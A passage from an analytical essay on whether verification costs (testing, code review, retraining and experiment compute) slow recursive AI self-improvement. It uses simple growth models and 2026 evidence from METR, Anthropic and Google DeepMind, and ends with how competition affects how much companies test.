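The cost could take several forms. The following calculations are illustrations with invented numbers, and they assume that λ is 1.

Suppose that checking always takes the same share of effort. If that share is a fifth, research gets 0.8*S* instead of *S*, and every doubling takes 25% longer. The exponent on *S* doesn't change, so neither does the condition for acceleration. With an *r* of 1.2 and a first doubling that takes a month without checking, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and an unlimited number would fit into about nine months. Spending a fifth of all effort on checking extends that to eleven and a half months, and spending half extends it to 18. Forethought, the research organization that published Eth and Davidson's report, makes the same argument about a shortage of good training data, saying that a constant handicap makes each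 step longer but doesn't prevent the next one from being shorter than the last.

Checking can take up a very large share of a self-improvement cycle. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent that used about 45 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) to evaluate one round of changes on 100 cases. The reasoning that produced the improvement took about 0.03% of the compute, and evaluation took most of the 14-minute cycle. The speed of such a loop depends almost entirely on how fast it can run tests. The agent saved some of this effort by starting with mechanical checks that used almost no compute, then asking a model for its opinion, which took thousands of tokens, and running the full evaluation last.

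A check might instead take a fixed amount of time, however good the software becomes. Suppose an improvement cycle lasts ten weeks, and two of those weeks are a trial that nobody can shorten. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the cycle takes 2.8 weeks, so it is only 3.6 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{0.2}=5\text{ times},$$

even if the rest of the work takes no time at all. Acceleration must eventually stop unless each cycle brings larger gains. But the limit may still be very high. In the example based on Chalmers's argument, one-month trials still let a system roughly triple its intelligence every year.

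Human review is probably a check with a minimum length, and extra copies of an AI don't help if only people can do the review. Davidson and Houlden leave it out of their forecasts by assuming that nobody pauses to understand a new system, make sure it is safe or assess legal risks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology lets AI do more research with each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Only the second effect would remove a human check from the cycle.

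*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies similar reasoning to algorithms. It predicts that AI will help most where results are easy to verify, such as making models run faster, and less with new model designs. The result could be a burst of growth that ends once the easily checked parts of training use almost no compute.

The third possibility is that checking takes a growing share of effort. Suppose the effort left for research grows only as *S*^(1−γ), where γ measures how fast checking crowds it out. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ(1−γ)−β), and progress accelerates only if

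$$r(1-\gamma)>1.$$

With an *r* of 1.2, any γ above about 0.17 stops the acceleration. The table shows this critical value for several levels of *r*, and the last column shows what it would mean after software had become 1,000 times as good.

| *r* | Critical γ | Share of effort left for research, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 32% |
| 1.4 | 0.29 | 14% |
| 1.9 | 0.47 | 4% |
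| 3.6 | 0.72 | 0.7% |

So at Davidson and Houlden's median, checking would have to take about two-thirds of the effort that once went into research by the time software was 1,000 times as good. At the top of their range, it would have to take more than 99%.

Shrinking gains could increase the testing effort this fast. Suppose each doubling of software always brings the same total gain in test scores, but through smaller and smaller upgrades. When upgrades are half as large, the system needs twice as many. In the worst case, each also takes four times as many trials, so testing increases eightfold. If nearly all effort already goes into testing, the loop keeps accelerating only if the available effort has grown more than eightfold in the meantime. Testing upgrades in bundles would lower that threshold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions a similar risk, that self-improvement could fizzle out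 because developers can't scale up feedback and evaluation fast enough while maintaining their quality.

However, β and γ could count the same testing burden twice. The researchers in the historical data had to test their ideas too, so β already includes any growth in the labor that testing required, and γ should cover only growth beyond that trend. But those estimates of *r* count researchers and leave out the chips they used, and much of the testing in AI research means running experiments on chips. If experiments became more demanding while compute was growing quickly, the estimates would miss much of the testing burden.

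### When the check is a training run

A developer who invents a better way to train models often can't confirm that it works, or benefit from it, without training a new model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this would slow recursive self-improvement. Training a leading model took about three months at the time.

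The note's simple theory starts with a loop in which software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With a λ of 1, that corresponds to an *r* of 1.25. Suppose each cycle also includes a training run. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the developer must also halve the length of the run. One doubling in training efficiency can do this, if it is used to train an equally capable model in half the time. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five. Retraining slows this loop about as much as a γ of 0.03 would, far less than the 0.2 needed to stop it. In a much more explosive loop, where one doubling is enough without retraining, two are needed with it.

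Eth and Davidson make the same point with a geometric series. If the first training run takes 100 days and each later run takes 80% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 500 days. This works because better software shortens the check, provided developers can spread a training run across enough chips to finish it sooner. The argument wouldn't apply to a check such as a month of use by real customers.

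Forethought's spreadsheet model gives larger delays. It starts when an AI has just taken over all research and software is already doubling about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in 2025. The initial training run used 10²⁹ calculations. Half of the compute then goes to finding better algorithms and half to continuous retraining. The table shows how long software takes to become infinitely good in the model. In reality, it would reach some other limit instead.

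| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | Initial run of 30 days | Initial run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the intelligence explosion take about twice as long if the initial training run takes 30 days, and about three times as long if that run takes 100 days. Part of the delay probably comes from giving half of the compute to retraining, which has a similar effect to spending a constant share of effort on checking.

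The theory and the spreadsheet differ mainly in what happens before AI takes over. In the theory, developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short by then. In the spreadsheet, AI takes over suddenly while training still takes months. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and doesn't model changes that need no retraining, such as better prompts and tools. These changes could allow a faster takeoff.

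### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

Compute for experiments may matter more than the length of a training run. A sceptic of a software-driven explosion argues that nobody knows whether a machine learning idea works until they try it, so a million brilliant AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. An optimist replies that the researchers would think harder about which experiments to run and learn more from each one.

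Economists describe this disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Here the inputs are labor (thinking, by people or AI) and compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the conditions for explosive growth with a fixed amount of compute. In terms of *r*, they are:

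| Substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easy (σ above 1) | *r* above 1 |
| Intermediate (σ equal to 1) | *r* times labor's share of research input above 1 |
| Hard (σ below 1) | Improvements must get easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because it would let human researchers alone cause an explosion.

The intermediate case, a σ of 1, makes a large difference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If labor's share of research input is also a third, and if Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 measure the return to labor and compute together, those values fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. Davidson and Houlden also assume a σ of 1, and their two hardware corrections reduce *r* by a similar proportion,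 from 4 to 1.7. Their estimate stays above 1 mainly because they had nearly tripled it beforehand to account for gains in ability and better use of trained models.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using much more compute per researcher, the two are good substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58, well into the range where an explosion is possible.

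They then allowed for the growing size of AI models. If a useful experiment has to be close in size to the largest models, its price rises even as each calculation gets cheaper. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

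The same 27 data points therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need large experiments. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed. The first estimate is also insecure, since it fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

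Epoch AI has argued for low substitutability by comparing AI research with other industries. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), it cites an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing. It argues that if AI research is similar, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

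A σ below 1 sets a maximum speed for research, however many researchers there are and however well they think. If labor and compute start out equally important, the maximum is

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

times the starting speed. An elasticity of 0.5 allows progress to become only twice as fast, and 0.7 allows about five times. But 0.83 allows 32 times, and 0.91 allows about 1,000 times. Small differences in σ therefore matter enormously.

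Forethought replies that the manufacturing estimates come from periods when the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change the ratio of thinking to compute by many orders of magnitude. It adds that economists find more substitution over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganize to use whatever is plentiful, and that fast AIs might reorganize their research in days. It also argues that factory data show the effect of adding workers but provide little evidence about the effect of smarter ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that replacing every employee of an AI company with someone as good as its best employee would make progress six times as fast.

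Another survey suggests that compute matters less than the intermediate model implies. Davidson and Houlden report that AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, thought their progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. If labor and compute had equal shares and σ were 1, progress would be 68% slower. The researchers were guessing about conditions that none of them had experienced.

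Forethought's most important reply is that experiments become more efficient. If better algorithms let a developer train the same model with half the compute, the developer can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. One objection is that the largest models grow too, so experiments near their size stay just as rare. Forethought answers that training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the previous decade, which made such experiments much rarer, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow.

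That is good evidence against a strict need for experiments at full size. But small experiments have to remain informative as the gap between their size and full size widens, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. However, predicting how one design will behave at a larger size is easier than choosing between two new designs. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the advantage of the newer optimizers they tested shrank from 1.4 times to 1.1 times as models grew.

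In Whitfill and Wu's model, the optimist needs useful experiments to keep getting smaller relative to the largest models. Learning from experiments a thousandth of full size doesn't change the condition for an explosion if that fraction stays fixed. Suppose extra thinking can't replace experiments at all, but the number of useful experiments grows as *S*^δ because AI gets better at learning from small ones. Research effort then also grows as *S*^δ, and progress accelerates if *r*δ is above 1. This is the earlier condition for checking that grows more demanding, with δ in place of 1−γ. To meet it, each tenfold improvement in software would have to make useful experiments more than 6.8 times smaller if *r* is 1.2, or more than 3.4 times smaller if *r* is 1.9.

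Developers could also rely more on improvements that need little compute to test, such as better prompts and tools. Forethought calls this a "strongest link" view of research, in which progress can continue as long as one route to better AI still works. It expects σ to be between about 0.83 and 1, so compute might not limit progress until software had improved by several orders of magnitude. Even so, it gives only a 10 to 40% chance of a software explosion, which it defines as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. In a later article on training data, Forethought adds that some algorithms work better when developers train with more compute. If holding training compute fixed halved the rate of algorithmic progress, it would also halve *r*, which could prevent the explosion.

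### Newer models and direct experiments

Trammell (2026) adds another limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Larger research teams, like extra copies of an AI, can duplicate one another's work, so progress depends on how well they divide the work and combine the results. Checking is part of this, because a team that builds on another team's result needs to know whether it is correct.

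*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids having to estimate σ. It asks how much more research a developer gets done when its AI improves by one point on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Acceleration sustains itself if

$$(\text{return to research})\times(\text{extra research per point})\times 6.5>1,$$

where 6.5 is the estimated effect of algorithmic efficiency on capabilities, in units that match the index. With a return to research of about 1, each point has to increase research by about 15%. The paper's rough estimate for recent models is 9%, based on a self-reported speed-up that its authors think is probably too high. They also expect the figure to be rising.

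Extra checking would make that 15% threshold harder to reach. Suppose a model that is one point better does 18% more work in total, but the share of work spent on checking rises from 20% to 23%. The work left for research then rises by only 13.6%, which is below the threshold. If the share had stayed at 20%, research would have risen by 18% and the loop would have met the threshold.

More data on past spending is unlikely to settle the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that AI companies give teams random amounts of labor and compute. Such trials would be expensive, but companies could replace some of the human labor with AI labor. A simpler option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

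Doubling labor may be too small a change to tell the theories apart. If labor and compute start out equally important, twice the labor with the same compute makes progress 1.33 times as fast with a σ of 0.5, 1.41 times with a σ of 1 and 1.46 times with a σ of 2. A manager could hardly estimate the speedup that precisely. With ten times the labor, progress is 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 times as fast, and a trial could distinguish these speeds much more easily. AI makes such a trial practical because a company can give one team ten times as many agents far more easily than it can hire ten times as many people.

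To estimate γ, which these trials wouldn't measure, a company would have to record how much labor and compute went into proposing each upgrade and how much into testing it, over several generations of models. *From AGI to ASI* calls for similar long-run measurements, "recursive improvement scaling laws" that would predict from early data when self-improvement will level off. But early data could be misleading, because a loop in which checking takes more and more labor and compute can still speed up at first, as in the example based on Bostrom's equation.

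## Whether checking slows AI development in practice

METR examined Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so checking was probably not slowing its progress severely. But Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks from the public version of the findings, so outsiders have to judge the effect of checking mostly from indirect evidence.

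### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

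The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

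METR concludes overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI still couldn't make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

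*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't see whether METR thought testing was close to becoming one. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers.

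Checking could also become a serious limit later, even if it allowed the speed of progress to double at first. Suppose a fifth of each research cycle originally went into checks that AI can't shorten. AI would have to make everything else about 2.7 times as fast to double the speed of the whole cycle, and 16 times as fast as it originally was to double the speed again.

### Code review at Anthropic

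In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Once AI's code is as good as people's, Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and only review it. If they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, review will become "the bottleneck to AI development".

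The eightfold increase limits how much human review can have held engineers back. If review used to take 20% of an engineer's working day and each line still takes as long to review, even an engineer who did nothing but review could merge only five times as much code. So either review originally took no more than an eighth of engineers' time, or they now spend less time reviewing each line. AI reviewers could explain faster review, but so could less careful reading.

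In Anthropic's retrospective analysis, the company's automated reviewer caught about a third of the bugs. These had already reached users, so catching them earlier would have been an improvement. But if engineers produced eight times as much code with the same number of bugs per line, more than five times as many bugs would still get through, even with the reviewer catching a third of them. The analysis also doesn't show how often the reviewer raises false alarms, which take engineers time to rule out.

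Automatic tests can't completely replace this kind of review. In a small experiment, METR (2025) found that an AI agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Tests show whether code works, while a reviewer also considers whether other engineers can understand it and build on it. AI has since improved at writing such code. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by May 2026.

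Anthropic's researchers also use AI to test ideas. One employee said that people have the ideas and the models "implement, test and evaluate them" about ten times faster than before. Anthropic still considers people better at deciding which results to trust, so AI has taken over more of running the tests than of interpreting them.

AI may also reduce the number of tests needed by choosing better experiments. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn during a session with Claude. It asked several models what they would have done next, and another copy of Claude compared their answers with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the better answer 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This doesn't show that the models have better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic chose only moments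 at which the researcher had made a mistake.

### How much faster coding helps

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much research speeds up when engineers produce eight times as much code. The simplest version of the argument has three steps:

1. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code and half on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results.
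2. Suppose also that research output is proportional to √(code × other work).
3. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the amount of other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The answer hardly changes if code is a poorer substitute for other work. Extra code is then worth less, but researchers also move time from coding to the other work that is holding them back, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

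Kwa's argument also gives a way to test whether checking strictly limits research. Suppose every piece of useful code required a fixed amount of other work, including checking. If AI did all the coding instantly, researchers could spend all their time on the other work, but they would only get twice as much of it done, so they could use at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests that the limit isn't that strict, unless much of the new code is of little use.

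Some of the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code may come from writing more lines for the same task. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although this estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic's code became longer by the same factor, the increase would be about 4.4-fold after adjusting for length, and the simplest version of the argument would give a speed-up of 2.1. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that the amount of useful code might have risen only about 2.5-fold, which would give a speed-up of about 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate of the speed-up is 2.5, which doesn't count AI's help with work other than coding.

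Making researchers faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because they still need compute to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed the formula

$$\text{software progress}\propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45},$$

where *L* is research labor, including work done by AI, and *C* is compute for research. Doubling labor alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, doubling compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. With no extra compute, labor has to speed up about 3.5 times to double the pace of progress.

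The table applies this formula to several estimates of how much AI speeds up labor. The guess of 1.55 comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and the 4 is the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers.

| Estimate | Speed-up of labor | Speed-up of software progress with no extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 1.55 times | 1.3 times |
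| Kwa | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic researchers | 4 times | 2.1 times |

Anthropic thought the researchers' answers were somewhat too high. People can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Kwa mentions an earlier METR study in which developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them about 20% slower.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead uses METR's result to estimate how much labor has sped up. Models improve through larger training runs as well as better software, so if only software progress accelerated, it must have become two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so labor must have sped up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that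 the current labor speed-up may be about 10 times. Anthropic employees informally report about 12 times.

These figures are much higher than Kwa's and Greenblatt's, partly because they are more recent and the models had improved. But Cotra's calculation would give too high a figure if Anthropic had been adding experiment compute faster than before.

### How much of the speed-up came from extra compute

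Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to add compute, because compute for testing ideas becomes more valuable when AI helps researchers produce more of them. Under Greenblatt's formula, increasing both labor and compute by a factor of *K* makes software progress *K* times as fast. Labor contributes a factor of *K*^0.55 and compute a factor of *K*^0.45, so compute gets 45% of the credit.

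If this split applies to METR's 80%, AI is directly responsible for about 44 percentage points of the acceleration, which is less than half, and experiment compute for about 36. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can use more chips for experiments without using more for its main training runs.

Anthropic did have more compute. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that total includes the cost of serving customers. Steady growth in compute would also help explain the earlier pace of progress rather than the acceleration, so Tadepalli's argument works only if experiment compute grew faster than before.

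Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". It also describes a weakness in the argument, which assumes Anthropic could keep getting more compute at the same price. If the price rose steeply, Anthropic would have bought less, and AI would deserve more of the credit for the acceleration. For AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of extra compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with each doubling.

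Part of the disagreement is about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic used more compute only because AI had given it more ideas to test, someone could fairly credit AI with the whole effect. But whether the company can keep getting compute for tests matters either way. Suppose software progress became 2.5 times as fast because labor and compute both grew 2.5-fold. If labor had grown that much without any extra compute, progress would have been only about 1.7 times as fast.

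### Google DeepMind's experience

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organizational investment.

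One would expect steady progress despite much faster coding if checking were the main constraint, but also if the company lacked good ideas or compute, or if AI mostly wrote unimportant code. The 88% figure doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations, because a person who steers an AI may be telling it what to build rather than checking its work.

AI may also have helped Google DeepMind less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up engineering most at Anthropic, less at OpenAI and much less at Google DeepMind. If so, the contrast with Anthropic could come from differences in the tools or in how people use them, even if both companies check their work equally well.

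Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, soon gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI's contribution may have grown quickly that autumn, or he may have been counting help that made development easier without changing the long-run trend. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, because each new model may be a smaller improvement.

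### What Lambert and Naam say about checking

Nathan Lambert and Ramez Naam are both skeptical of the fastest forecasts, but only some of their arguments concern checking. Lambert observes that most post-training work goes into the last few percent of performance, which is mainly a point about diminishing returns. Developers would still have to find those last improvements even if they had a free, instant and perfect test.

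Checking matters more in Lambert's other argument, that a leading model has to improve on many measures at once without getting worse on any. Suppose a developer tests 50 abilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a decline. If the tests are independent, a harmless upgrade will fail at least one of them 92% of the time. To reduce this to about 5%, the developer has to require much stronger evidence of a decline on each test, and then needs about 2.5 times as many tasks per ability to detect the same real declines.

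METR's results count against Lambert's forecast of roughly linear progress, at least so far and for well-specified tasks. The index covers many benchmarks, so Anthropic couldn't have doubled its rate of growth by improving on just one. But a year of faster progress doesn't show that the last few percent have become easy, and progress may have been slower on tasks that are hard to grade.

Naam mainly argues that benchmarks overstate how much models have improved at everyday work. This argument concerns the accuracy of tests rather than the time they take. If Naam is right, the doubling that METR measured may overstate the real acceleration too. METR is also uncertain about the link between these scores and broader ability.

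In Naam's data, the tasks that OpenAI's employees gave to AI lengthened slowly. Diminishing returns could explain this, but so could the need to check the results. An employee who has to review the AI's work may prefer to give it five one-hour tasks instead of one five-hour task, because mistakes are easier to find before the AI has built on them. Task lengths alone can't show how much longer the tasks would have been if nobody had needed to check the results.

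### Signs of a checking bottleneck

O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that faster coding puts more pressure on hardware and on the systems that verify results. If that pressure were already the main thing slowing progress, data from AI companies should show it.

| Evidence | If checking were the main brake | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | Code would wait for review, so the amount merged would rise little | Rose eightfold at Anthropic |
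| Pace of capability gains | Faster coding would make little difference | About doubled at Anthropic, with no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind |
| Compute for experiments | Extra compute would speed up progress a lot | Large effect in Tadepalli's calculation, but nobody measured it directly |
| Length of tasks given to AI | People would keep tasks short enough to review | Slow growth at OpenAI, according to Naam |
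| Time spent on each stage of development | Testing and review would take up a growing share | No breakdown by stage in METR's public report |

The first two rows suggest that checking wasn't the main thing slowing AI development at Anthropic in 2026. The evidence from Google DeepMind and OpenAI could reflect a checking bottleneck, but it also fits several other explanations. Whether the third row shows a checking bottleneck depends on what counts as checking. Researchers run experiments to find out whether their ideas work, so a shortage of compute for experiments is a kind of checking bottleneck even when nobody is waiting for a review.

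The last row would be the most informative, especially if a company also recorded how often candidates succeed. If good ideas are running out, a growing share of candidates should fail their tests. If checking is the problem, candidates should wait longer for a test or a decision, even if the same share succeeds. Adding reviewers or test machines would noticeably speed up progress in that case, but would help much less if the company lacked good ideas.

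Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three kinds of data that companies could publish: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. The compute data could show whether experiment compute has grown as Tadepalli expects. Outsiders could tell whether checking causes delays only if companies also published how long candidate upgrades wait to be checked.

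### Whether competition leads developers to check less

A company racing its rivals has a reason to skip safety checks, because other people may bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. It has less reason to skip competence checks, because it falls behind if it adopts a worse model or breaks its own training code. Competition therefore also gives it a reason to test well.

An AI company won't necessarily test everything thoroughly. *My picture of the present in AI* describes much AI research as tolerant of unreliable code, since researchers usually run experiments in small, self-contained projects. An error in one of these may waste an afternoon, while an error in the code for a major training run could waste months of computing. A sensible company would check the training code much more carefully, and could check the experimental code less without slowing itself down.

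Competition is more likely to cause harm when the losses come later. In an example with invented numbers, two companies start equal. One stops reviewing its code carefully and immediately works 25% faster, but the faults it misses slow it down by another 2% every month. After about 11 months it is working more slowly than its careful rival, but its early lead keeps its total work ahead until about the end of the second year. A company that thought the race would be over in a year would do better to skip the reviews.

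If several companies chose to test less, checking would slow AI progress less at first, but accumulated errors would slow it more later. Better AI might repair the faults before they caused much delay, as in the rapid rewrites of old software. Data from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't show whether competition has made the companies test less.

Competition can also increase the total amount of testing. If companies keep their results secret, each has to find out which ideas work, including ideas that a rival has already rejected. Anthropic, for example, removed much of METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers. If five companies separately test the same 1,000 ideas, they run 5,000 tests, when 1,000 would be enough if they shared the results.
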